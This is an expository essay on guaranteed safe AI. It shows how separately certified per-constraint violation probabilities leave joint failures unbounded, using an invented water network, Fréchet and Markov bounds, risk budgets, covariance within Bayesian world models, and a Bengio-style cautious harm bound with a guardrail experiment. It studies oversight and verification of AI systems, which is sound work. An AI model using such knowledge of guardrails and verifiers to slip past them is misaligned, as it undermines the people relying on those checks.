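# Common-cause failures and correlated constraint violations in probabilistic world models

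## What a separate guarantee for each safety constraint says

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail because of one shared cause. Three pumps in the same basement will rarely break down on the same day for unrelated reasons, but a flood stops all three. A shared cause can also make an AI system violate several safety constraints. A safety constraint is a formal statement of something that must not happen, such as the pressure in a water main rising above a limit. One line of AI safety research aims to prove, before a system runs anything that matters, that it has only a very small probability of violating such a constraint. Proving this separately for each constraint gives a list of small probabilities, but the list doesn't show how often violations happen together. Anyone who assumes the violations are unrelated may badly misjudge how likely they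 are to occur together.

### World model, specification, verifier

The research is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a family of approaches that put three components around an AI system. The system is treated only as a *policy*, a rule that uses everything the system has observed and done so far to pick the next action or give a probability for each possible action. The policy may be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

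The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. Here it is probabilistic, so given a state of the world and an action, it returns the probabilities of what comes next. The *safety specification* sets out which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* works out how well the policy meets the specification in the world model and produces a certificate that outsiders can check.

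A specification is a function ψ(π, m) of the policy π and the world model m. Its value is between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates it. For a single constraint, the natural choice of ψ is the probability that π breaks the constraint in m. The system passes if the verifier can place that probability in a permissible range, such as at or below 0.001.

Neither of that function's two arguments is the actual water network (or power grid, or road). A bound of 0.001 therefore means that if the world behaves as m describes, the policy breaks the constraint with probability at most 0.001. Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee as one "with respect to the world model", and they treat even a formal proof that failure has probability zero as a proof relative to the model. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) make the same point about formal verification in *The Singapore Consensus*, a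 research agenda from a conference with more than 100 participants, where they write that it gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". A wrong model is a large danger of its own, but separate guarantees have a problem even when the model is exactly right.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) through various kinds of testing up to 10, and count only the top three levels as strong. A level 9 verifier gives a *sound* bound, which means that the true probability of a violation, within the model, is no higher than the number on the certificate. It may be much lower. A constraint with a certificate of 0.001 could have a violation probability of 0.0002, or of zero, so the certified figure should be used in later arithmetic as an upper bound, not an estimate.

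### Where the approach stands in 2026

Nobody can yet do this for the most capable AI systems. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how such systems behave. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a publicly funded £59m programme that aims to get closer. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes it as an effort to let many AI agents model and verify critical systems. The programme's director revised the plan in May 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had progressed faster than the agency expected, and that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme now puts most of its effort into general tools for modelling and proof, starts its applications with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027. ARIA has dropped a planned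 second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. The programme's thesis still lists water and wastewater operations as an example domain.

In the revised thesis, a specification can still be an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome. The thesis also addresses whose specification it should be. Ammann wants processes in which diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate over acceptable risks, and quantitative bargaining solutions for combining their preferences, including when those preferences are only partly known.

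Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) develop some of the mathematics for this in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a study of how a society should decide which options to permit when each person reports both how much she values every option and which ones she can accept. One of their rules, the disapproval veto core, lets a group of s people out of n block an option if none of them accepts it and all of them prefer more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the option space to it. With 20 people, someone acting alone can block only what lies in the worst 5 per cent of her own ranking, while five people who agree can block anything in their shared worst quarter. A process like this could produce a long list of prohibitions, each included because a different person or group insisted on it, and the list may grow as a developer takes the stakeholders more seriously.

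### Twenty constraints on a water network

As an invented example, suppose an AI policy runs a town's water network for one day, opening valves, switching pumps and dosing chlorine. Twenty stakeholders have each set one constraint. The hospital requires a minimum pressure at its inlet, and the fire service requires a minimum reserve in the water tower. The dialysis clinic limits the chlorine level, the engineers who maintain an old cast-iron main limit the pressure inside it, and an angling club downstream limits how much water the network may draw from the river. The other fifteen constraints are similar. For each constraint, the verifier has certified that the probability of a violation during the day is at most 0.001.

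A *violation* is the event that the policy breaks a given constraint during the period the guarantee covers, here one day. We write Vᵢ for a violation of constraint i. A two-minute dip in the hospital's pressure and an outage from morning to night each count as one violation, so the term doesn't indicate how severe the failure was.

A *per-constraint guarantee* is an upper bound on the probability, under the world model, that the policy violates one particular constraint. A *joint guarantee* is an upper bound on the probability of an event involving several constraints, such as the policy violating at least five of them. The town has twenty per-constraint guarantees, P(Vᵢ) ≤ 0.001 for each constraint i, and no joint guarantee.

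Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a specification may be a conjunction of inequalities on reachability probabilities, where a reachability probability is the chance that the system ever enters some set of states. The town's twenty certificates fit that description: P(V₁) ≤ 0.001 *and* P(V₂) ≤ 0.001, and so on up to P(V₂₀) ≤ 0.001. The "and" joins separate inequalities, each about one constraint, and the list contains no term such as P(V₁ and V₂). It is still easy to mistake the list for a guarantee about all the constraints together, because all twenty inequalities are true together.

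There are still decent reasons to give each constraint its own guarantee. A party that cares about one constraint gets the guarantee it asked for. The angling club, for example, can check the certificate for its own constraint without trusting the water company or reading the other nineteen certificates. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this kind of low-trust checking as one of the main attractions of the whole approach.

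A *common cause* is one condition or event that makes violations of several constraints more likely together. For example, a power cut at the main pumping station lowers the pressure at both the hospital and the school, and the tower starts to drain towards the fire service's minimum. *Positive dependence* means that one violation is more likely when another has occurred, or P(Vⱼ | Vᵢ) > P(Vⱼ). Someone who hears that the hospital has lost pressure should think it more likely that the school has too, even though the hospital's taps don't affect the school's.

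Common causes are the usual source of positive dependence, but one violation can also cause another directly. If the pressure in the cast-iron main exceeds its limit and the main bursts, water drains from the tower into the street. Dependence can also be negative. High pressure in the main and low pressure at the hospital tend to occur on different days, so one violation is, if anything, slight evidence against the other. A real list of constraints will probably include both positively and negatively dependent pairs, which is one reason to be wary of any single figure for "the correlation".

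### Chance and ignorance

The probability of 0.001 on a certificate can combine two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance variation in the world, which would remain even if the engineers knew everything about the network. Pumps fail, for example, and many households water their gardens at the same hour on a hot afternoon. The other is uncertainty about which model is right. Perhaps nobody has dug up the cast-iron main in decades, and the records fit a pipe in good condition almost as well as a half-blocked one.

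Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to represent ignorance as well as chance, and they allow two approaches. In the Bayesian approach, the builder assigns probabilities to the competing models given the data (the *posterior*) and averages over them. When there is no good basis for such probabilities, which is called Knightian uncertainty, the model returns a set of probability distributions, and the verifier must establish the bound for each one. They suggest something like this second approach for human behaviour, which is too complicated for a model that is both accurate and readable.

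The same violation probability can describe different risks, as the hospital's constraint shows in two hypothetical towns. In Ashford, the engineers know their pipes perfectly, and the chance of a violation is 1 in 1,000 each day, independently of every other day. In Burwick, the posterior probability is 0.999 that the main is sound, in which case the hospital never loses pressure, and 0.001 that it is blocked, in which case the hospital loses pressure every day. Both towns have a violation probability of exactly 0.001 for tomorrow, so a Bayesian verifier would issue them the same certificate.

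Now let the policy run for 1,000 days without anyone learning from experience. The expected number of bad days is one in both towns. In Ashford the chance of at least one bad day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and there will most likely be none, one or two of them. In Burwick the chance of at least one bad day is still 0.1 per cent, but if there is one, there are a thousand. The state of the main is a common cause of all of them. (A verifier that had to establish the bound separately for each possible main would refuse Burwick its certificate, since in one of the two cases the violation is certain.)

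Here, one constraint's failures on different days share a cause. The same kind of ignorance can also correlate the failures of different constraints on a single day, which is the case that matters for the town with twenty stakeholders.

### Any, five or more, all twenty

Let N be the number of constraints that the policy violates during the day. Given twenty certificates of 0.001 each:

- How likely is at least one violation, P(N ≥ 1)?
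- How likely are five or more, P(N ≥ 5)?
- How likely is it that the policy violates all twenty, P(N = 20)?

If harm added up across violations, the per-constraint figures would be enough to compare one policy with another, and we would not need N. A year with twenty bad days, one violation on each, would be as bad as a year with a single day on which all twenty constraints are violated, because both years contain twenty violations.

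Harm does not add up like that, partly because the town copes with small failures by using whatever still works. If the hospital loses pressure, the water company sends a tanker or opens a valve from the neighbouring district. If the company owns four tankers, it can supply any four customers who have lost their water but not a fifth, so five is a sensible number to use in the second question. Some of the constraints also protect the fallbacks. The reserve in the tower is there for fires, but it also keeps the taps running during a power cut. If the fire service's constraint and the hospital's are broken on the same day, the reserve that could have helped the hospital has been used up. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a trustworthy backup system and "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, but each layer helps only if it still works when the one before it fails.

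Regulators, too, care about both the size and the frequency of accidents. A *societal risk curve* shows how often per year a society will tolerate adverse events of each magnitude, and Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to encode such criteria. Placing the water policy on the curve requires knowing how often it produces a day with one failure, five failures or twenty. The number of failures is a crude measure of magnitude, since one violation at the hospital may well be worse than six that leave people with brown lawns. But it reflects whether failures occur together, which no single certificate in the list does.

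Each stakeholder accepted its 0.001 risk separately. The hospital may have found it tolerable because it could move its patients to the clinic across town on a day without water. The clinic also has a certificate for 0.001, and may have been counting on the hospital in the same way.

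## What separate guarantees imply about any, several or all constraints failing

The hospital and the clinic may each be relying on the other as a fallback. If their two violations are independent, the policy violates both constraints on the same day with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If the only cause of either violation is a power cut at the main pumping station, which lowers the hospital's pressure and upsets the clinic's chlorine dosing at the same time, the two violations always happen on the same day, and the probability is 0.001, a thousand times higher. If the hospital loses pressure only on days of very high demand and the clinic gets too much chlorine only on days of very low demand, the probability is zero. Both certificates are correct in all three cases, so they don't determine how often the two violations coincide.

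The calculations below show what the town can conclude from twenty correct certificates if nobody knows how the violations depend on one another. They use a probability of exactly 0.001 for each violation. If the true probabilities are lower, the upper limits still hold, but the lower limits may not.

### Twenty counters on a calendar

If tomorrow is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 days on a calendar, a constraint with a violation probability of 0.001 fails on exactly one of those days. Each stakeholder puts one counter on the day their constraint fails. The certificates fix the number of counters but not which days they are on.

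The probability of at least one violation is the share of days that have at least one counter on them. It ranges from 0.1 per cent, when all twenty counters lie on the same day, to 2 per cent, when they lie on twenty different days. Because each constraint has only one counter, the probability that the policy violates all twenty constraints is 0.1 per cent if the counters all share a day and zero otherwise.

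For m constraints with violation probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the same reasoning gives the *Fréchet bounds*. Maurice Fréchet derived them in 1935, though they were already implicit in George Boole's work of 1854:

- max pᵢ ≤ P(N ≥ 1) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₘ)
- max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(N = m) ≤ min pᵢ

The upper limit on P(N ≥ 1) is the *union bound*, often called Boole's or Bonferroni's inequality. It follows from scoring each day 1 if any constraint fails and 0 otherwise. This score is never larger than N, the number of violations that day, so its average, P(N ≥ 1), is no larger than the average of N, which is the sum of the constraints' failure probabilities. The two averages are equal only if no two violations ever occur on the same day.

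The probability that at least one constraint fails is no lower than the highest individual violation probability, and the probability that all of them fail is no higher than the lowest. Both bounds are exact when the failures are nested, meaning that whenever one constraint fails, every constraint at least as likely to fail also fails.

The lower limit on P(N = m), the probability that all m constraints fail, comes from applying the union bound to the events that each constraint holds. If two constraints fail with probabilities 0.7 and 0.8, they hold with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, so at least one holds at most half the time, and both fail at least half the time. When violations are rare, this limit is zero and therefore has no practical use.

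*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) gives the union bound as the exact maximum probability that at least one constraint fails, over all joint distributions with the given individual probabilities. Lowering the town's 2 per cent bound to 1.5 per cent therefore requires some information about the dependence between failures.

### Five violations on one day

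The expected number of violations is E[N] = p₁ + … + pₘ, where pᵢ is the probability that constraint i is violated. Here it is 0.02, regardless of how the violations depend on one another. This is because N is the sum of twenty scores, each 1 if its constraint is violated and 0 otherwise, and the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. With the pᵢ fixed, dependence changes only how the violations are grouped.

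A day with at least five violations uses up at least five counters, and twenty counters can fill at most four such days. P(N ≥ 5) is therefore at most 4 in 1,000, or 0.4 per cent. The general rule is

P(N ≥ k) ≤ (p₁ + … + pₘ) / k

which is a case of Markov's inequality. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, use it for statisticians who test many hypotheses at once and can live with a few false alarms, but not with k or more. They also prove that it can't be improved without further assumptions, by constructing a case that attains it. In the town's terms, nothing goes wrong on 99.6 per cent of days, and on the other 0.4 per cent the policy violates five constraints picked at random. Any particular constraint is among the five a quarter of the time, so its violation probability is 0.001, which is what its certificate allows.

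A physical network could come close to this. Suppose four pumping stations each supply five of the stakeholders, each station fails on one day in a thousand, and no two fail on the same day. Each failure then breaks five constraints, so the town runs out of spare tankers on 0.4 per cent of days.

If a single disaster breaks all twenty constraints, so that all twenty counters lie on one day, the probability of five or more violations is only 0.1 per cent, because five counters are enough and the other fifteen add nothing. Several moderate causes can overwhelm the tankers more often than this, and an engineer who looks only for one cause that could break all twenty constraints may miss them.

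Dividing the sum by k can give a needlessly high limit when the probabilities differ. Suppose four constraints are lax, with a violation probability of 0.1 each, and the other sixteen stay at 0.001. The sum is 0.416, so dividing by five gives a limit of 8.3 per cent for five or more violations. But any five violations include at least one of the sixteen strict constraints, and by the union bound, at least one of those is violated on at most 1.6 per cent of days.

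Ramachandra and Natarajan credit Rüger (1978) with the general upper bound on the probability that at least k of m constraints fail. Each r from 0 to k − 1 gives a candidate bound, which is the sum of all but the r highest failure probabilities pᵢ, divided by k − r. The smallest candidate, or 1 if they are all larger, is the tightest bound that holds under arbitrary dependence. With k = 1 this is the union bound, and with k = m it is the smallest pᵢ, the upper Fréchet bound for "all".

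### The error from assuming independence

Multiplying separate guarantees without data on dependence means assuming that failures are independent. Reliability engineers call one form of the product rule Lusser's law, after the engineer Robert Lusser. It applies to a series system, which works only if every component works. If the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs. For example, two components with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 make a system with a reliability of 0.76, lower than that of either component.

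A policy that must respect all twenty constraints is like a series system with twenty components. If violations are independent, the probability of a day without any is 0.999²⁰, or about 0.9802, so the probability of at least one is about 1.98 per cent.

A redundant system, such as a set of backup pumps, fails only if all its components do, so if the failures are independent, its failure probability is the product of theirs. For twenty independent constraints that each fail with probability 0.001, the probability that all of them fail is 0.001²⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. The probability that five or more fail is about 1.5 in 100 billion. There are 15,504 ways to choose five constraints out of twenty, and each choice has a probability of 0.001⁵ × 0.999¹⁵ of being exactly the set that fails. Six or more violations add almost nothing to the total.

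These are the results for the invented town, with the same twenty certificates in every row:

| How the violations fall | At least one | Five or more | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same day | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Independently | 1.98% | 1.5 in 100 billion | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| In four separate groups of five | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0 |
| All on the same day | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If violations are independent, the probability of at least one is 1.98 per cent, which is close to the highest possible value. The true probability can be higher by only about a hundredth of that figure, when no two violations occur together. If violations tend to occur together, 1.98 per cent is too high, by a factor of almost 20 in the extreme case.

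Assuming independence puts the probability of five or more violations near the bottom of the possible range, and the true probability can be about 260 million times higher. Someone in the town who assumes independence will expect a day with five or more violations about once in 180 million years, but the certificates are also consistent with one every 250 days.

One identity explains why the errors go in opposite directions. The expected number of violations is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each count:

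E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) + P(N ≥ 2) + … + P(N ≥ 20) = 0.02

Under independence, P(N ≥ 1) accounts for nearly all of the 0.02, because a day with one violation rarely has another. A common cause moves violations onto days that already have some. That lowers P(N ≥ 1), and since the sum is fixed, the probabilities of higher counts have to rise. P(N ≥ 1) equals 0.02 divided by the average number of violations on a day that has any. That average is about 1.01 under independence and 20 if everything fails together. Positive dependence therefore tends to give the town fewer days with violations, but many more violations on those days.

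Dependence between constraints makes many violations together more likely when violations are rare, but I would not call this a law. If each of twenty constraints failed half the time, the probability of five or more violations would be 99.4 per cent under independence and only 50 per cent under total dependence. In that case the threshold of five is below the expected number of violations, which is ten. For safety constraints, the expected number should be far below one.

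A more general result covers costs that don't depend only on crossing a threshold. In *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009) define the *correlation gap* as the expected cost under the worst possible dependence, divided by the expected cost under independence. They show that the gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, if the cost never falls as violations are added and is *submodular*, meaning that a violation never adds more cost when others have already happened.

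"At least one violation" is a cost of this kind, since the first violation adds 1 and later ones add nothing. The gap approaches its limit of 1.58 when there are n mutually exclusive events, each with probability 1/n, and n is large. One of them is then certain to happen, whereas the probability of at least one would be only about 63 per cent if they were independent. The town would need a thousand constraints, each with a violation probability of 0.001, to get this close to the limit. With twenty, its gap is 1.01.

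No such limit exists when the cost is *supermodular*, meaning that each further violation adds more than the last. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a planner who buys capacity for a supply network before knowing who will need it. Each of twenty customers turns up with probability one half. Capacity for nineteen costs 19 in advance, and capacity for the twentieth costs 3 more. Any unit bought later costs 2²⁰, or about a million.

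If the customers decide independently, all twenty turn up with probability 1 in 2²⁰, so going without the twentieth unit has an expected cost of 1, and the planner saves 3 by doing so. If instead the customers all turn up half the time and all stay away the other half, the expected cost of the missing unit is 2¹⁹, more than half a million, although each customer's probability of turning up is the same as before.

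The town's four tankers create a cost of the same type. The number of customers left without a tanker is zero for up to four violations, then rises by one with each further violation. Under independence, the average number of stranded customers per day is about 1.5 in 100 billion. If all twenty constraints fail together on one day in a thousand, sixteen customers go without on that day, and the average is 0.016, about a billion times higher. Total dependence is the worst arrangement for the average number of stranded customers, but groups of five are the worst for the number of days with five or more violations. The town therefore has to choose which measure matters to it before it can say which kind of dependence is worst.

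### Checking the constraints in pairs

Violations can be independent in every pair of constraints and still depend on each other in larger groups. Suppose an engineer checks all 190 pairs of twenty constraints and finds that the two violations in each pair are exactly independent, so that both happen with probability one in a million. The figures for full independence may still not apply.

The counting argument also works for pairs. The expected number of violated pairs is 190 × 0.000001, or 0.00019 a day. A day with five or more violations has at least ten violated pairs, so the probability of such a day is at most a tenth of 0.00019, which is 0.000019, or 0.0019 per cent. Ramachandra and Natarajan give a formula for the tightest possible upper limit when the single probabilities are equal, and prove that some joint distribution reaches it. With the town's numbers, their formula gives the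 same figure.

The knowledge about pairs is worth having, since it lowers the limit from 0.4 per cent by a factor of about 210. But the new limit is still more than a million times higher than the figure for full independence. For all twenty violations, the limit is one in a million instead of 10⁻⁶⁰. Someone who sees a table of pairwise correlations with a zero in every cell therefore can't assume that large clusters of violations are negligible. (This is one reason why the choice of a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, matters so much.)

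Examining the pairs barely lowers the limit on the probability of at least one violation, from 2 per cent to 1.998. Ramachandra and Natarajan show that the union bound is at most 4/3 of the limit for pairwise independent events, whatever their number and probabilities. Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, determines how far this extends to other submodular costs. For these costs, the factor of 4/3 holds for up to four events, but an earlier AI-assisted counterexample showed that it can fail for five. As the number of events grows, the worst-case factor approaches e/(e − 1), the same value as for full independence.

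### Splitting a risk budget

Separate guarantees can still safely limit the probability of at least one violation, however the violations depend on each other, provided that someone adds up the individual risk limits. The town can choose the total risk it will accept, ε, and give each constraint a share εᵢ, so that the shares sum to no more than ε. If the verifier certifies each constraint at its own share, then by the union bound the probability of any violation is at most ε.

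The existing figure of 0.001 applies to each constraint, not to the whole list, for which the risk of at least one failure could be 2 per cent. To keep that risk to 0.1 per cent, the town needs twenty certificates of 0.00005 each, or an unequal split with the same total if some constraints are harder to meet than others.

The Danish grid operator, Energinet, requires firms that offer reserve power to have the full amount available at least 90 per cent of the time. In *Bidding in Ancillary Service Markets*, Herstad, Kazempour and colleagues work out how much a fleet of electric cars can offer under this rule. Three conditions must hold at once, covering how much power the fleet can shed, how much extra power it can take, and how much room is left in the batteries. They let each condition fail for up to a third of the permitted 10 per cent of the time. If each could fail for the whole 10 per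 cent, the fleet could fall short up to 30 per cent of the time. The split is exact if the three kinds of shortfall never overlap. If they do overlap, the fleet is more reliable than the rule requires and could have offered more.

Engineers call the union bound *conservative* in this sense. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, apply the word to a decision whose true violation probability is far below the permitted level, or whose cost is far above the best achievable. If the town's twenty violations always happen together, a policy with twenty certificates of 0.00005 has a total risk of at most 0.005 per cent, a twentieth of the 0.1 per cent that the town would accept. As a result of this extra safety, the town may spend more on pumping than it needs to, or draw less water from the river than it could.

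Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, note that dividing the allowed failure probability equally among the constraints, the usual recommendation, can be conservative when the constraints are positively correlated. They also construct a case where a single random quantity determines whether two constraints hold and, given enough data, every possible split rules out every decision.

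Suppose the town's hospital and school together accept a 1 per cent risk, and the only danger is a power cut that no policy can prevent. The power cut has a probability of 0.8 per cent and always affects both, so the total risk is 0.8 per cent, which is acceptable. But separate guarantees require a share of at least 0.8 per cent for each constraint, or 1.6 per cent in total, which exceeds the limit. Unless the verifier can check the two constraints together, it has to reject a policy that both stakeholders would accept.

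A budget can also cover "five or more" violations, and the individual certificates can then be looser. Lehmann and Romano's rule lets each of s tests use k times the share it would get under the union bound. To keep the probability of five or more violations to 0.001, the town needs certificates of 0.00025 instead of 0.00005. For "all twenty", one strict certificate is enough, since the probability that every constraint fails can't exceed the smallest certified probability.

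The looser budgets help less when the target is strict. A town that loses its fallbacks at the fifth violation might reasonably want the probability of that to be at most one in a million. If it didn't know how the violations depend on each other, it would need twenty certificates of 0.00000025, each 4,000 times stricter than those it has. If the violations were independent, its current certificates would keep the probability 65,000 times lower than the target.

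## How uncertainty inside one world model links the violations

The town's twenty certificates leave a wide range for days with five or more violations, from none at all up to 0.4 per cent. The world model behind the certificates contains more information than they do, including how the violations depend on each other. In a Bayesian world model, chance events inside the candidate models, such as a storm, can link violations, and so can doubt about which candidate is true. Both links exist even if one candidate describes the network perfectly, as one does in all the examples below. (If none of them does, the errors can be larger still.)

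### Two sources of covariance

The *covariance* of two violations is P(Vᵢ and Vⱼ) − P(Vᵢ)P(Vⱼ), the amount by which the probability of both exceeds what it would be if they were independent. Let w(m) be the posterior probability of candidate m, and pᵢ(m) the probability that the policy violates constraint i if m is true. The certified probability is the average of pᵢ(m) over the candidates, weighted by w(m), so p̄ᵢ = Σ w(m) pᵢ(m).

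Within candidate m, the probability of both violations is pᵢ(m)pⱼ(m) + cᵢⱼ(m), where cᵢⱼ(m) is their covariance in that candidate. Averaging this over the candidates and subtracting p̄ᵢp̄ⱼ gives

Cov(Vᵢ, Vⱼ) = Σ w(m) cᵢⱼ(m) + [Σ w(m) pᵢ(m)pⱼ(m) − p̄ᵢp̄ⱼ]

The first term is the average covariance within the candidates. The term in brackets is the covariance of the two violation probabilities across candidates. Statisticians call this decomposition the law of total covariance, and reliability engineers use a similar formula for separately written versions of a program.

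Storms contribute to the first term. Suppose every candidate includes storms that cut the power to the main pumping station. The hospital and the school then tend to lose pressure on the same days, whichever candidate is true, and more data about the network won't change that.

An unknown parameter that several constraints share contributes to the second term, the covariance of the violation probabilities across candidates. Suppose nobody knows whether the cast-iron main is half-blocked. The hospital's and the school's violation probabilities are both high in the candidates where it is and low in the others. The two violations can therefore be independent within each candidate and still have a positive covariance overall. The term can also be negative. If the pumps may be either weaker or stronger than their handbook figure, the hospital is more likely to fall below its minimum pressure in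 candidates with weak pumps, and the main is more likely to exceed its maximum in candidates with strong ones.

The two terms correspond to chance and ignorance, which *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Builders of learned world models often approximate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and treating their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this approach as a practical remedy for the overconfidence of single networks. In principle, such an ensemble could also be used to estimate the bracketed term. An engineer would run the policy in every network, record all twenty violation probabilities each time, and see which rise and fall together.

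A general measure of disagreement among the networks cannot replace those twenty probabilities. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues that when a system plans to avoid collisions, uncertainty about the dynamics spreads smoothly across situations while the risk of a collision is concentrated at sharp boundaries, so the two may hardly correlate. Likewise, the networks could disagree widely about the water level in a half-full tower but agree about the hospital, or the reverse.

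### Twenty constraints and one old pipe

Suppose the town's main is sound with posterior probability 0.99, in which case the policy violates no constraints. With probability 0.01 the main is blocked, and the policy then violates each of the twenty constraints with probability 0.1 on any given day, independently of the others. Each constraint's daily violation probability is therefore 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as certified.

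The probability of at least one violation is 0.01 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 0.88 per cent, compared with 1.98 per cent under independence. The probability that a given pair fails together is 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million under independence. When the main is blocked, five or more constraints fail on 4.3 per cent of days, so the overall probability of five or more failures is about 0.043 per cent, which is about 28 million times the figure under independence.

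The covariance within each candidate is zero, so the total covariance equals the second term, 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.000099. The correlation coefficient is only about 0.1. An engineer who saw pairwise correlations of 0.1 might call them weak and multiply the probabilities.

The result depends heavily on how the same 0.001 splits into the probability of the bad case and the damage done in it:

| Posterior probability of the bad case | Failure probability of each constraint in it | At least one | Five or more |
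|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.98% | 1.5 in 100 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.82% | 1 in 7 million |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.88% | 0.043% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3 | 0.33% | 0.25% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Among these rows, five or more violations are most likely when the bad case breaks six constraints on an average day, rather than all twenty.

Unfavourable candidates are easy to miss. If an engineer trains ten networks and each is like a random draw from the posterior, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them has a blocked main, in which case the estimated covariance would be zero.

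Storms could produce the same single-day figures in a second town where the engineers know every pipe, storms come on 1 per cent of days, and each constraint fails with probability 0.1 during a storm. As with Ashford and Burwick, the difference between the towns appears over many days. In 1,000 days, the stormy town has a 35 per cent chance of at least one day with five or more violations. The town whose main may be blocked has only a 1 per cent chance, but if the main is blocked, it can expect about 43 such days.

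The towns should also react differently to a first violation. In the stormy town, a loss of pressure at the hospital raises the other nineteen probabilities to 0.1 until the weather clears. In the other town, the same loss proves that the main is blocked, and the probabilities stay at 0.1 until someone repairs the main. The second town can also inspect the main with a camera before switching the policy on.

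### What separate averaging discards

The violation probabilities form a table with a row for each candidate model and a column for each constraint. Each of the twenty certificates is the weighted average of one column. In the town with the doubtful main, one row has 0.1 in every cell and the other has zeros.

Now suppose there are twenty unfavourable candidates instead of one. Each has a posterior probability of 0.01 and threatens a different constraint, which fails with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.8, no constraint can fail. The column averages are again 0.001, so we can't tell the two tables apart from those averages alone. But here at most one violation can happen on any day, so the probability of five or more violations is zero, and the probability of at least one is 2 per cent.

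The remedy is for the verifier to calculate the probability of the relevant event, such as five or more violations, within each candidate before averaging over the candidates. This keeps both terms of the covariance, but analysing a joint event in every candidate is harder than checking constraints one at a time.

Engineers can also lose the dependence earlier, by averaging the candidate models themselves into one model and testing the policy in that. Suppose the town's twenty constraints come into play one after another during the day. In the averaged model, each fails with probability 0.001 regardless of what happened before, so the probability of five or more failures drops back to 1.5 in 100 billion.

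*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the condition under which such averaging does no harm. A *Markov decision process* is a model in which the current state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state. If these transition probabilities are redrawn at random in every period, a policy's expected return depends only on their averages. If they are drawn once and then stay the same, as when a pipe is blocked and stays blocked, the averages are no longer enough, and finding the best policy is intractable in general, even with only two candidate sets of probabilities.

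### A plausible but cautious theory

Even a correctly calculated average may not be what the town wants, because it combines the case where the main is sound with the case where it is blocked, and only one of these is true. If the main is blocked, the probability of five or more violations is 4.3 per cent every day, a hundred times the average.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true model, which nobody knows. They compare the candidate models, which they call theories, to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. If the committee votes, the member who is right may be outvoted. If it always adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, that estimate can't be too low, but one eccentric member could block every action. Their method is a compromise that counts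 a theory's warning only if the theory is plausible enough.

The results depend on the assumptions that the list of theories is finite or countable and that it includes the true theory, whose prior probability is above zero. Each theory must also give a probability for a yes-or-no event called harm, given the action under consideration and the data so far.

In the simpler case, the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and no two theories describe the same distribution. The rule then selects the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. After enough observations, the harm probability under the selected theory is at least as high as under the true one.

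The proof is short. With enough data the true theory, τ\*, has the highest posterior probability. Write h(τ) for the harm probability under theory τ, and τ′ for the selected theory. Then

P(τ\* | data) · h(τ′) ≥ P(τ′ | data) · h(τ′) ≥ P(τ\* | data) · h(τ\*)

The first inequality holds because τ\* has the highest posterior, and the second holds because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ\* | data) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ\*). The theorem doesn't state how many observations are enough, which limits its use as a certificate.

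An agent that acts on what it learns changes the data it will see next, so its observations are not independent draws. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability and keep a running total of those probabilities. They retain a theory if its own probability is at least a fraction α of the total so far, including itself. Their bound on the probability of harm is the highest harm probability among the retained theories. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at all times and for every action considered.

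This works because the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely to ever fall far below its prior. If the data come from τ\*, the reciprocal of its posterior never rises in expectation, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the true theory is among those retained.

In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The 1,024 possible lists are the theories, all equally likely at the start. Rewards vary randomly around each arm's mean, and if one exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent's goal of high rewards therefore conflicts directly with safety. A guardrail forbids any action whose estimated probability of an explosion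 is above a limit. The experiment compared guardrails based on both rules with one that used the posterior average and one that was given the true theory, over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

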